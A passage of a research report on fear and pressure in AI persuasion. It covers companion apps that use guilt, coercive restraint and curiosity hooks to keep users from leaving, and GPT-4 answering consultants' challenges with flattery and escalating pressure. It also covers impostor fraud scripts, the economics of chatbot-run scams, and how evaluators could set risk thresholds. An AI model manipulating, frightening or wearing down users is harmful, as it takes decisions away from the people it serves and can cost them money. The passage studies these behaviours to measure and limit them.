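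Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Selection could therefore distort DeepMind's results in another way, because there is least reason for a chatbot to frighten people who already agree with it, and they are the easiest to get to sign.

The paper reports no evidence that conditions with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on signing. This is weak support for the claim that facts alone don't produce action, because it compares only 15 conditions in one experiment (r = 0.05) and eight in the other (r = 0.18). Both results are compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.5. The direct comparison of factual and other strategies is better evidence for the claim.

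The conversations had less effect on actions that took money or effort. In the earlier experiment, they raised donations from people's own bonuses by 8p on average. People also clicked a button to raise money for the campaign 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, but this effect was no longer significant when one of the eight petitions was left out of the analysis.

People's preference for AI over human advice, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), may not change what they do. The study gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the decision. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third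 of a standard deviation. It also tested advice, which is milder than what a chatbot instructed to persuade would attempt.

### How the predictions compare with the chatbot experiments

These experiments test the broad predictions about chatbots better than the predictions about particular kinds of fear.

| Prediction | Verdict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague doom with no action has little or no effect | Untested | Fear went with less change in DeepMind's policy conversations, but the cue count does not separate fear with a remedy from fear without one |
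| Personal danger plus one easy step raises action a little | Untested | Chatbots raised petition signing by 13 to 20 points, but not with fear as a separate strategy |
| A false deadline adds little | Untested | Sabour's taught agent rarely used urgency |
| Commands slightly reduce the effect | Untested | None of the experiments compared commands with polite wording |
| More fear after an objection slightly reduces action | Untested | DeepMind's negative correlation could come from this or from selection |
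| Fear does less for costly or repeated actions | Untested for fear | Chatbots in general had small effects on donations and effort |
| Fear of acting stops some people from acting | Untested | The DeepMind and petition studies counted actions people took, not help they failed to seek |
| Denying every way out has little effect or reduces action | Untested | None |
| A chatbot that can answer people persuades more than fixed text | Supported in policy and finance, mixed in health | In health, DeepMind's manipulative chatbot changed more people's sides than the cards did, but the goal-only one strengthened fewer people's views |
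| Bad advice persuades less than good advice | Untested | Sabour's manipulative agents moved about 60% of financial choices to harmful options, but the neutral agent was not trying to persuade |

DeepMind's result therefore doesn't contradict the older research, which predicts that vague warnings of doom will have an effect somewhere between a modest loss and a small gain. Any true effect in that range could produce a weak negative correlation.

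Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data. Researchers could then sort the chatbot's frightening replies by whether they offered a remedy and whether they came before or after the user's first objection. If fear was associated with less change only when it came after an objection, the chatbot was probably frightening people it was already failing to persuade. If fear that came before any objection was associated with just as little change, that explanation would be less convincing.

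## Fear and pressure in deployed chatbots and in fraud

Laboratory studies of persuasion mostly measure whether a chatbot changed someone's mind. Companies that run companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a commercial reason to care whether the user keeps talking, an outcome researchers call engagement. A message can increase engagement even if it fails to persuade the user.

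### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The apps used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of these conversations, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas said the team had expected a much smaller number.

The researchers tested real apps with simulated users. A GPT model wrote the user's side of four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a ready-made goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app, for a total of 1,200 farewells, and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

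| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a benefit or reward for staying | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Implies that the user can't leave without permission | 13% |
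| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

The rate varied widely by app. It was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai, 14% for Chai and 0% for Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing. The 37% average excludes Flourish. Across all 1,200 farewells, the rate was 31%.

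The average was 43% in an earlier version of the research. Leaving out Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies, raises the average, so it can't explain the fall. The later version counts only replies that both coders classified the same way, which would lower the figure if the earlier count was less strict. Neither average is a good estimate for any one app.

The tactics also appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship with the user. But many users never trigger them, because they leave without saying goodbye. In a preliminary study of three apps, only about a quarter of users said goodbye.

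### How much longer people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues then ran preregistered experiments, publishing their analysis plan in advance. They report a total of 3,300 American adults in their summary, but the three experiments that followed the audit add up to 3,458.

In the first of these, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the team had built on GPT-4. On-screen instructions then told them to choose one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie's reply, assigned at random, was either neutral or used one of five tactics from the audit. People could then leave immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes.

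The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
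| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics increased engagement. Compared with a neutral goodbye, the most effective tactic added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds, and the others each added about one message and between 26 and 47 seconds. The Harvard Gazette describes the largest increase as up to 14-fold. Users sent an average of 3.60 messages after the most effective tactic and 0.23 after a neutral goodbye, a ratio of about 16, so the 14 seems to be the difference between the two divided by 0.23, rounded down. The ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone kept talking after a neutral goodbye.

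The effects on the number of messages ranged from 0.43 to 1.31 standard deviations, well above the average of 0.29 for fear appeals. But sending another message takes very little effort, so these results don't show that the same tactics would persuade someone to move their savings.

The set-up may have made participants more or less likely to stay than ordinary users. They said goodbye because they were instructed to, so some may have been happy to continue. But people who take paid studies usually want to finish, and nobody had told these participants they would earn a bonus for extra minutes.

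Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute conversations before the goodbye. Fear of missing out increased engagement by about the same amount in both. The team did not test relationships that had lasted for months, where guilt might matter more.

### Curiosity and anger

In the experiment on conversation length, people who got the fear-of-missing-out reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who got the neutral one. Enjoyment was about 57 in every group, so it does not explain why people stayed.

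The reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People had to answer to find out what Jessie wanted to say, which would explain why this reply produced more messages. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 50 for each tactic, everyone who had received this reply expressed curiosity.

The other tactics worked partly through anger. People who felt angrier after Jessie's reply sent more messages and wrote more words, but did not stay longer. They seem to have written short, irritated corrections. After Jessie pretended to grab one person by the arm, the person asked, "Are you threatening me?"

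The evidence for the role of anger is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the tactics. The researchers assigned the replies at random, but they could not assign anger, and people rated how they had felt only after the conversation. Anger could prolong an argument with a chatbot, but it could also result from a long one. The researchers interpret the anger as reactance, but they asked people only whether they felt angry, aggravated or mad, not whether they felt that Jessie had threatened their freedom.

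Politeness may have kept more people in the chat than anger did. In the conversations the researchers read, 43% of people replied courteously (one offered to come back after eight in the evening) and 15% reacted negatively. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. These figures exclude people who closed the chat without replying.

Whether a user's angry reply counts as a success therefore depends on what an evaluator measures. Experiments on reactance found that angrier people were less persuaded, so a chatbot that annoys a user while arguing for an investment should be less persuasive. But an angry reply still adds to the number of messages, so a company that tuned its chatbot to get as many messages as possible could end up rewarding it for making people argue.

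This also supports one explanation of the DeepMind result, that people who argue longer encounter more appeals to fear. Something other than fear may have annoyed them in the first place.

### What the pressure costs a company

Coercive restraint and emotional neglect extended conversations by a minute or less and raised people's intention to quit by 24 to 28 points. They also made people more likely to say they would criticise the app to others and to think someone should sue its maker. The neutral reply in this experiment was a rather cold "Okay. That's all for now", so the differences might have been larger with a warmer goodbye.

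People who read the reply that used fear of missing out were no more inclined to quit or complain than those who read the neutral one, although they rated it as more manipulative. This tactic kept people longest and was also one of the safest for the company, so complaints would be a poor way to detect it. But participants were imagining an app from one line of text. The experiment did not measure whether anyone stopped using a real app, or how people feel when an app promises "one more thing" repeatedly.

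Recognising the tactic may partly protect users. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate them were less likely to stay out of curiosity. This agrees with earlier findings that people resist persuasion more when they notice it.

### Missing out is different from being harmed

None of the six tactics is a fear appeal in the usual sense. Emotional neglect describes harm to the chatbot, so it is closer to a guilt appeal. Coercive restraint may alarm people, but it doesn't describe a danger and a way to avoid it. "Fear of missing out" is a misleading name, because Jessie's reply described no loss and mainly made people curious.

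A chatbot could use either kind of message on the saver who is about to log off. "Before you go, I noticed something odd about your savings" withholds information that the saver has to stay to get. "If you leave your money where it is tonight, you will regret it" warns of harm, and a saver who believes it might well leave the chat at once to open the banking app.

Fear of harm can thus reduce engagement when it changes a decision. It should increase engagement mainly when the chatbot presents itself as the remedy, or when the chatbot names no remedy and the worried user keeps asking questions. De Freitas and colleagues tested neither case.

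### Consultants who challenged a chatbot's analysis

Pressure can also increase when users question a chatbot's answers. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees from the paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

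When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 usually defended it, in three stages:

1. It added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, more arguments and attempts to build rapport.

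The emotional appeals in this study were friendly. The model agreed with consultants, copied their language and wrote about what "we" should do. Walsh gives no examples of the model frightening anyone, so the study is evidence about pressure in general rather than fear in particular.

The logs show how GPT-4 responded when challenged, but they don't establish how many decisions the pressure changed. Randazzo suggests that people may accept an answer because the model has persuaded them or worn them down. To test this, researchers would need to compare these people's final recommendations with those of a group whose challenges received a neutral reply.

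Accounts of the study also differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to check GPT-4's answers, so they may be a subset of the 244.

Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently, and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defended its recommendation was not necessarily defending a mistake. Downes adds that people also defend their work when asked to justify it. That is a fair point about the first stage, since more evidence is a reasonable response to a request for evidence, but it is a weaker defence of the flattery.

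People can also follow bad advice without any of this pressure. The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, reports an experiment in which people who used GPT-4 for business problem solving performed 23% worse than those who worked without it. Even participants who had been warned that the tool might be wrong did not challenge its answers, which suggests that its replies to objections were not what misled them.

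The consultant study is most useful for the central puzzle because its chatbot, GPT-4, added emotional appeals after people resisted. DeepMind's chatbot may have done the same with fear. GPT-4 used flattery rather than fear, but nobody had instructed it to manipulate people.

### How fraudsters use fear

Fraud involves decisions that no ethical experiment could reproduce. DeepMind's participants risked about a pound, whereas an impostor may ask for someone's life savings.

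Suppose the saver gets a call from someone who claims to work for the bank's fraud department. "A criminal is inside your account right now. I have opened a safe account for you. Move everything there in the next ten minutes and stay on the line while you do it." The script contains every part of a strong fear appeal:

- The danger is severe, because the saver could lose everything.
- Susceptibility is as high as possible, because the theft is supposedly happening to this person now.
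- The caller promises that the safe account will remove the danger, which is response efficacy.
- The saver already knows how to make a transfer, and the caller offers to help, so self-efficacy is high too.

The ten-minute limit is a false deadline, and earlier research suggests that false deadlines may add a little to the effect. Keeping the saver on the line probably matters more, because a saver who hangs up may hear counter-arguments from a friend or the real bank.

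Other impostors claim to control the danger themselves. For example, a caller may pretend to be a tax official and threaten the person with arrest unless they pay. This threat is closer to coercion than to a warning, but the caller again offers one immediate action that will supposedly end the danger.

People do lose money to such calls, so fear can accompany a very costly decision, but it is harder to tell how much the fear contributes. The false story itself gives people a reason to send their savings to a stranger's account, and a calm caller could tell the same story: "We have noticed an unusual payment, so we are moving customers to new accounts." The effect of fear is the difference in how often people send money after the frightening call and after the calm one. Comparing either call with an honest one would show the effect of the lie.

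Even a small effect of fear could do serious damage. If one in 1,000 people would pay after a calm scam call, and a frightening version has an effect of d = 0.3 (the top of the predicted range for a personal danger with one easy step), the usual conversion gives a rise in the share who pay from 0.10% to 0.17%. That difference would be hard to detect in an experiment, but across a million calls it means about 720 more victims.

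### Why records of fraud can't show how well fear works

Official figures put reported fraud losses at billions of dollars a year in the United States alone. These totals reflect the great harm fraud does, but not how often a frightening call succeeds, because people who hang up rarely report the call. If 1,000 people report losing money to the same script, the fraudsters may have made 10,000 calls, a success rate of 10%, or ten million, a rate of 0.01%.

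Even detailed interviews with victims would not solve this problem. Suppose fraudsters make 8,000 frightening calls and 2,000 calm ones, and 1% of people pay after a calm call. The table shows what investigators would find if they interviewed every victim.

| True effect of fear on the share who pay | Victims of frightening calls | Victims of calm calls | Share of victims who describe fear |
|---|---|---|---|
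| Doubles it | 160 | 20 | 89% |
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Halves it | 40 | 20 | 67% |

Most victims would describe a frightening call even if fear had halved the fraudsters' success rate. To tell the three cases apart, investigators would need to know how many calls of each kind failed.

Fraud records leave out most failed attempts, which makes fear look more effective than the evidence supports. DeepMind's transcripts have the opposite bias.

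Fraudsters' continued use of frightening scripts is some evidence that fear works. Scripts that fail lose them time and money, so the ones they keep using are probably profitable. But these scripts may not be the most effective ones available. Fraudsters may use them because other fraudsters do, or because fear fits the pretext of a stolen account. Frauds that rely on romance or the promise of high returns can also take a person's savings.

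A bank could learn more by sending harmless imitation scams to customers who had agreed to take part. It would randomly assign them to receive calm or frightening wording, with the same story and link in both versions. A third version could offer an exciting refund, to test whether any strong emotion hurries people into clicking. If 5% of people clicked after the calm version, the bank would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. The test would still measure only clicks, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than transferring all the money in an account.

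### Scams run by chatbots

A chatbot could play the impostor, answer the saver's doubts and keep going for hours. Experiments suggest that the best models have the skill to do this. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute with nearly 20,000 conversations about policy issues. AI models moved people's views about five points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and got people to give more of their own money to charity.

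Tadepalli argues that there is no sign of this skill having the large real-world effects that the experiments suggest, even though election campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion and stresses how hard it is to know how persuasive current systems are.

The lack of visible evidence is only weak reassurance about AI-run scams. It is more reassuring about elections, because a campaign that swayed millions of voters would leave traces in polls and results. A scam takes place in private, its victims may be too ashamed to report it, and those who do may not know whether a person or a machine wrote the messages.

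Chatbots could also make fraud worse without being any more persuasive than people. A scam is profitable when:

share of people who pay × average payment > cost of each attempt

If victims pay £2,000 on average and a human caller costs £3 per attempt, the scam makes money only when more than 0.15% of the people called pay, or about one in 670. If a chatbot costs 3p per attempt, that threshold falls to about one in 67,000. Frightening scripts that criminals now abandon because too few people fall for them would become worth using, and they would reach many more people.

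To detect such a change, investigators would have to count attempts as well as losses. Banks and phone companies could help by recording suspected scam messages that nobody answered and noting whether a person or a chatbot probably wrote them.

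## How evaluators should set risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer or regulator has to act, for example by adding safeguards to a model or delaying its release. Anyone who sets one for chatbots that use fear has to decide what to measure, how much of it to tolerate and how to treat an uncertain result. The thresholds now in force define what to measure more clearly than they define the other two.

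### Company and legal thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory.

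The definition gives no figures for how large a change must be to count as substantial or how many people it must affect. The company also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs was below the alert threshold. The effect was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise a 35% share to 66% and a 1% share to 3.5%. The card does not give the threshold, so readers can't tell how close 3.6 came to it.

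The definition is also about harm, while the published result is about changed beliefs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company now tries to assess expected harm more directly instead of looking mainly at capability. As a safety margin, if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it adds safeguards as though the model had. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but how strict it is depends on what counts as ruling the level out.

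The framework gives the company a lot of discretion. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. The 2026 version added lower levels for significant but not severe harm in some areas, such as biological weapons, though not for manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) partly meets this criticism by including independent external testing in its chapter on manipulation. Under the framework, though, the company's own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

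Other developers differ in whether they treat manipulation as a severe risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage policies and rules for model behavior. Anthropic made no commitment on persuasion in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

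Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only when these practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The article doesn't specify how likely or how large the harm must be. The ban would surely cover a lie that made one saver lose their home, but it might not cover one that cost a million savers £5 each. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Companies that sign it are expected to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but they can decide how much risk is acceptable.

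### Counting cues, measuring success or estimating harm

An evaluator could limit how often a chatbot tries to manipulate people, how often it succeeds, or how much harm it does. The same model can pass one of these limits and fail another. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never did, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A limit on attempts would have flagged Gemini 3 Pro, even though it stayed below DeepMind's alert threshold for successful manipulation.

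The best argument for counting attempts is moral. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, even when it changes nothing. If a chatbot invents a statistic to scare a saver, and the saver checks it and leaves the money where it is, someone has still tried to take the decision away from the saver. This can be a wrong even if software has no intentions, because a company that trains or instructs a chatbot to frighten people does have intentions, or is at least careless.

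Counting manipulative cues is also practical, since evaluators can collect a model's replies before release without involving the public. But the count is a poor measure of risk. In DeepMind's experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded. A company could also lower its count by replacing many clumsy attempts with a few effective ones.

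Measuring success against a baseline catches tactics that nobody thought to list, and it doesn't require a judge to decide whether a warning was exaggerated. But the result depends heavily on the baseline: DeepMind's chatbot looked most effective in finance partly because the finance cards persuaded so few people. The measure also counts good persuasion, so a chatbot that gets smokers to quit would score as badly as one that talks savers into a fraud.

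Evaluators can use an estimate of expected harm to distinguish these two chatbots, and to compare a common tactic that has no effect with a rare one that works. But several of the inputs are guesses, and multiplying them can produce a number that looks much more exact than it is. The estimate also doesn't count the wrong done by a failed attempt.

Expected harm is the best basis for a risk threshold, because these thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm. Evaluators should address the moral objection to manipulation with a separate rule of conduct, such as a limit on how often a chatbot exaggerates dangers without being told to. A chatbot that meets one of these standards should still have to meet the other.

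### A formula for expected harm

The simplest version of the estimate counts decisions:

extra harmful decisions = high-stakes conversations × share with the tactic × change in decision rate × share of changed decisions that are harmful

The change in decision rate is the difference between what people do after the frightening reply and what they would have done after a calm one. To judge the whole chatbot instead of its use of fear, evaluators would compare what people do after using the chatbot with what they would have done without it.

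Suppose a chatbot has a million high-stakes conversations about money. In each, 10% of people would choose a harmful option anyway, and every extra person who chooses it is worse off. The chatbot uses two kinds of fear:

| | Crude fear | Fear with an easy step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 5% | 0.5% |
| Number of conversations | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Effect (d) | 0 | 0.43 |
| Share who choose the harmful option | 10% | 19.5% |
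| Extra harmful decisions | 0 | About 475 |

Evaluators who counted cues would rank crude fear as ten times worse than the rarer tactic, although the rarer tactic causes all of the harm. A trial comparing this chatbot with a calm one would miss the harm too, because 475 extra decisions per million conversations is a rise of less than 0.05 percentage points. Detecting a rise that small would take about six million people per group.

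All of these inputs are invented except 0.43, the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for frightening messages with an efficacy statement. That figure is probably too high here because many of the experiments behind it compared the frightening message with no message or a neutral one, while the formula uses a calm reply that recommends the same step as the comparison. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

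| Change | Extra harmful decisions per million conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 475 |
| The effect is 0.2 | 190 |
| 0.43 is the effect on intentions, and behaviour changes about half as much | 225 |
| Only half of the extra choices are harmful | 235 |
| 1% would choose the harmful option anyway | 60 |
| 50% would choose it anyway | 925 |
| Crude fear has an effect of 0.05 (crude fear only) | 420 |

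The drop from intention to behaviour is based on the ratio from Webb and Sheeran's experiments, so an evaluator who measured only what savers planned to do would overstate the harm by a factor of about two.

Most researchers would consider the effect of 0.05 in the last row negligible, but across 50,000 conversations it causes almost as much harm as the effective tactic.

 A tactic can be both nearly useless to a persuader and dangerous in bulk.

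How often the tactic appears in conversations also depends on who controls the chatbot. In ordinary use, the rate depends on the model's own tendency to use it. A fraudster can instruct the model to pair fear with an easy step in every conversation, and 10,000 such conversations would produce about 950 extra harmful decisions. Evaluators should estimate this number separately for ordinary use and for misuse.

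Counting decisions treats all of them as equally bad. If 475 savers lose £200 each, the total is £95,000, and if they lose £20,000 each, it is £9.5 million. Multiplying the number of decisions by the average loss gives a figure that a regulator could compare with other risks, at least where the harm is financial.

### What a null result can exclude

If evaluators test crude fear and find no difference between the frightening and calm replies, how reassuring this is depends on how many people took part. The table covers the case where 10% of people choose the harmful option after a calm reply. The second column gives the rise that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. The third gives the top of the 95% confidence interval if the two groups are exactly equal in the study.

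| People per group | Rise the study would probably detect | Rise it can't exclude | Extra harmful decisions in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 7 points | 4.3 points | 2,150 |
| 1,100 | 4 points | 2.5 points | 1,250 |
| 15,000 | 1 point | 0.7 points | 340 |

DeepMind's experiments had about 375 people per group in each country, or about 1,100 per group across the three countries for one topic. A null result from a study of that size is compatible with 1,250 extra harmful decisions per million conversations, more than twice as many as the effective tactic causes in the example. Finding no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that a common tactic is safe.

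### Why the limit should apply to the upper bound

A company can pass a threshold on the average estimate by running a small, noisy study. Applying the threshold to the top of the plausible range instead makes it harder to pass with a small study, which gives the company a reason to collect more data.

Suppose a regulator allows at most 500 extra harmful decisions per million conversations. If chatbots use crude fear in 50,000 of those conversations, the limit is a rise of one percentage point in the rate of harmful decisions among them. A study with 6,900 people per group could rule out a larger rise if it found no difference between the groups. But a harmless chatbot would fail this study half the time, because the frightened group would often make slightly more harmful decisions by chance. With about 14,000 people per group, a harmless chatbot would pass 80% of the time.

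The other inputs are uncertain too. One way to account for this is to draw each input at random from its plausible range, calculate the total, repeat this thousands of times and take the value that 95% of the totals fall below. This is better than setting every input to its highest plausible value, which would overestimate the total because the inputs are unlikely to all be that high at once.

An average effect can also hide harm because frightening messages vary so much. If half of the crude replies had an effect of 0.4 and the other half an effect of −0.4, the average would be zero, but harmful decisions would still increase. In the first 25,000 conversations, the share of people who choose the harmful option would rise from 10% to 18.6%, or about 2,160 more harmful decisions. In the other 25,000, it would fall from 10% to 5.1%, or about 1,220 fewer. The net increase would be about 940,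 because a share of 10% has more room to rise than to fall. Evaluators should therefore measure the share of people who act, over many different replies, instead of calculating it from an average d.

A fraudster would do even better by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, so a chatbot's most effective replies matter more for misuse than its typical ones.

Deciding how many harmed people to accept in return for a useful chatbot is a political and moral choice, so no calculation can show that 500 is the right limit. The company that sells the chatbot has an interest in the answer, so it should at least publish the limit before it sees the results.

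Google DeepMind also considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case releasing one more adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, none of them has to act.

### Designing the test

One experiment could supply most of the missing evidence. Participants receive £10 in an account that will grow to £12 if they leave it alone for a week, and they can ask a chatbot about it. Some get a frightening reply, falsely warning that the provider may freeze withdrawals. Withdrawing early is the harmful option because it loses them the extra £2. At the end, the experimenters repay that £2 to everyone who withdrew early.

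The experimenters, and not the chatbot, should decide at random who gets the frightening reply, which avoids the selection problem in DeepMind's correlations.

They should also vary the threat and the offered action separately, which gives four groups:

| | No action offered | "Withdraw it now with one tap, and your £10 is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Calm reply | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Frightening reply | Group 3 | Group 4 |

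Without this design, evaluators could average the effects of a tactic that works and one that doesn't, and conclude that fear is harmless. However, the design requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fear adds four points more when the reply offers an action than when it doesn't, a study needs about 1,900 people in each group, or 7,700 in all.

Participants should be free to close the chat at any time without losing their payment. The experimenters should still record what happens to the £10 of everyone who leaves, and count them in their original group. If they dropped these people from the analysis, they would miss both those who left out of defensive avoidance and those who left to withdraw the money.

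The week matters because people can change their minds after the chat. A saver who panics and withdraws at once is easy to count. But a questionnaire at the end of the chat would misjudge a saver who resists the chatbot on Monday and gives in on Thursday, or one who later asks a friend and decides that the warning was nonsense.

A second version should make doing nothing the harmful choice by requiring participants to claim the £12 and frightening some of them about the claims process.

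Evaluators will need to repeat such tests in different settings, because King reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another. King also reports that DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and agents (models that can act for the user). If an agent can withdraw the money itself, a frightened saver can take the harmful option with no effort.

### Testing the people most at risk

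A general sample can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose fear raises the share who choose a harmful option from 10% to 25% among the 5% of users who are most vulnerable, and has no effect on anyone else. The average rise across all users is then only 0.75 percentage points. A study of the general public would need about 26,000 people per group to detect it, while a study of vulnerable users alone would need about 100.

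It is hard to know whom to recruit. Article 5 of the AI Act refers to vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Research on fear appeals suggests that evaluators should also recruit people who doubt they can cope, since they may be the most likely to respond to a threat with denial or paralysis. These people can be inside or outside the legal categories. For example, a wealthy, healthy 40-year-old who has never managed their own money could doubt their ability to cope after a divorce.

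People who are vulnerable to one tactic may not be vulnerable to another. Someone who feels helpless, for example, might be the least likely to follow a frightening instruction but the most likely to give up on seeing a doctor. Evaluators should therefore look for both kinds of harm in each group.

DeepMind recruited its participants through crowd-working platforms. People who take many online studies have probably been in deceptive ones, and may be more suspicious than a lonely person who has talked to the same companion chatbot for months. Results from such samples shouldn't be the only evidence that a chatbot is safe for people in distress.

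### Cost, ethics and honest warnings

Companies that train frontier models could afford to run these studies for every new model, even with two groups of 15,000 people. At £5 a person, 30,000 participants would cost £150,000, which is very little for such a company. Recruiting that many people also seems feasible. AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, that a single government team ran in two years.

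Not every model needs a full set of trials. Evaluators could count cues in each new version, which takes little work, and run a trial when a tactic becomes more common or a new one appears. DeepMind has published the materials for its experiments, so other teams can build on them.

The ethical objection is more serious. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they used small stakes partly for that reason. At the end, their participants watched a video about the study's purpose and had to pass a quiz on it, but a week-long experiment would leave people believing a false warning for longer. Experimenters could tell participants at the start that some statements may be untrue, but this would make them more wary and make the effect of fear look weaker than it is.

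People may treat £2 very differently from their life savings, so tests with small stakes may not show how fear affects larger decisions. A company can study real decisions without frightening anyone on purpose. If it finds that its deployed chatbot exaggerates dangers, it could introduce a fix for a random half of users first. Any difference between the two groups' later decisions would show the effect of the exaggeration. Nobody would see more frightening messages than before, though the company would have to keep the delay short and extend the fix to everyone immediately if signs of serious harm appeared.

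A strict limit on fear could also block accurate warnings. Suppose a chatbot gives accurate but alarming medical advice in 10,000 of its million conversations, and this raises the share of people who seek help from 60% to 66%, an effect size of about 0.14. If a filter removed these warnings, about 600 fewer people would seek help, which is more than the 475 harmful decisions caused by the effective tactic in the earlier example.

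Such mistakes are likely with automated judges because effective manipulation may be rare. If 0.5% of conversations contain it and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, at least about two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms. A person should check a sample of the flagged replies against the facts.

Filters should also rewrite a frightening reply before deleting it. For most people, frightening wording seems to add little to a calm version that keeps the true danger and the recommended action. Google DeepMind already tracks how often its models refuse reasonable requests. Evaluators could track suppressed warnings in the same way, and subtract the loss to people who needed them from the benefits of any limit on fear.
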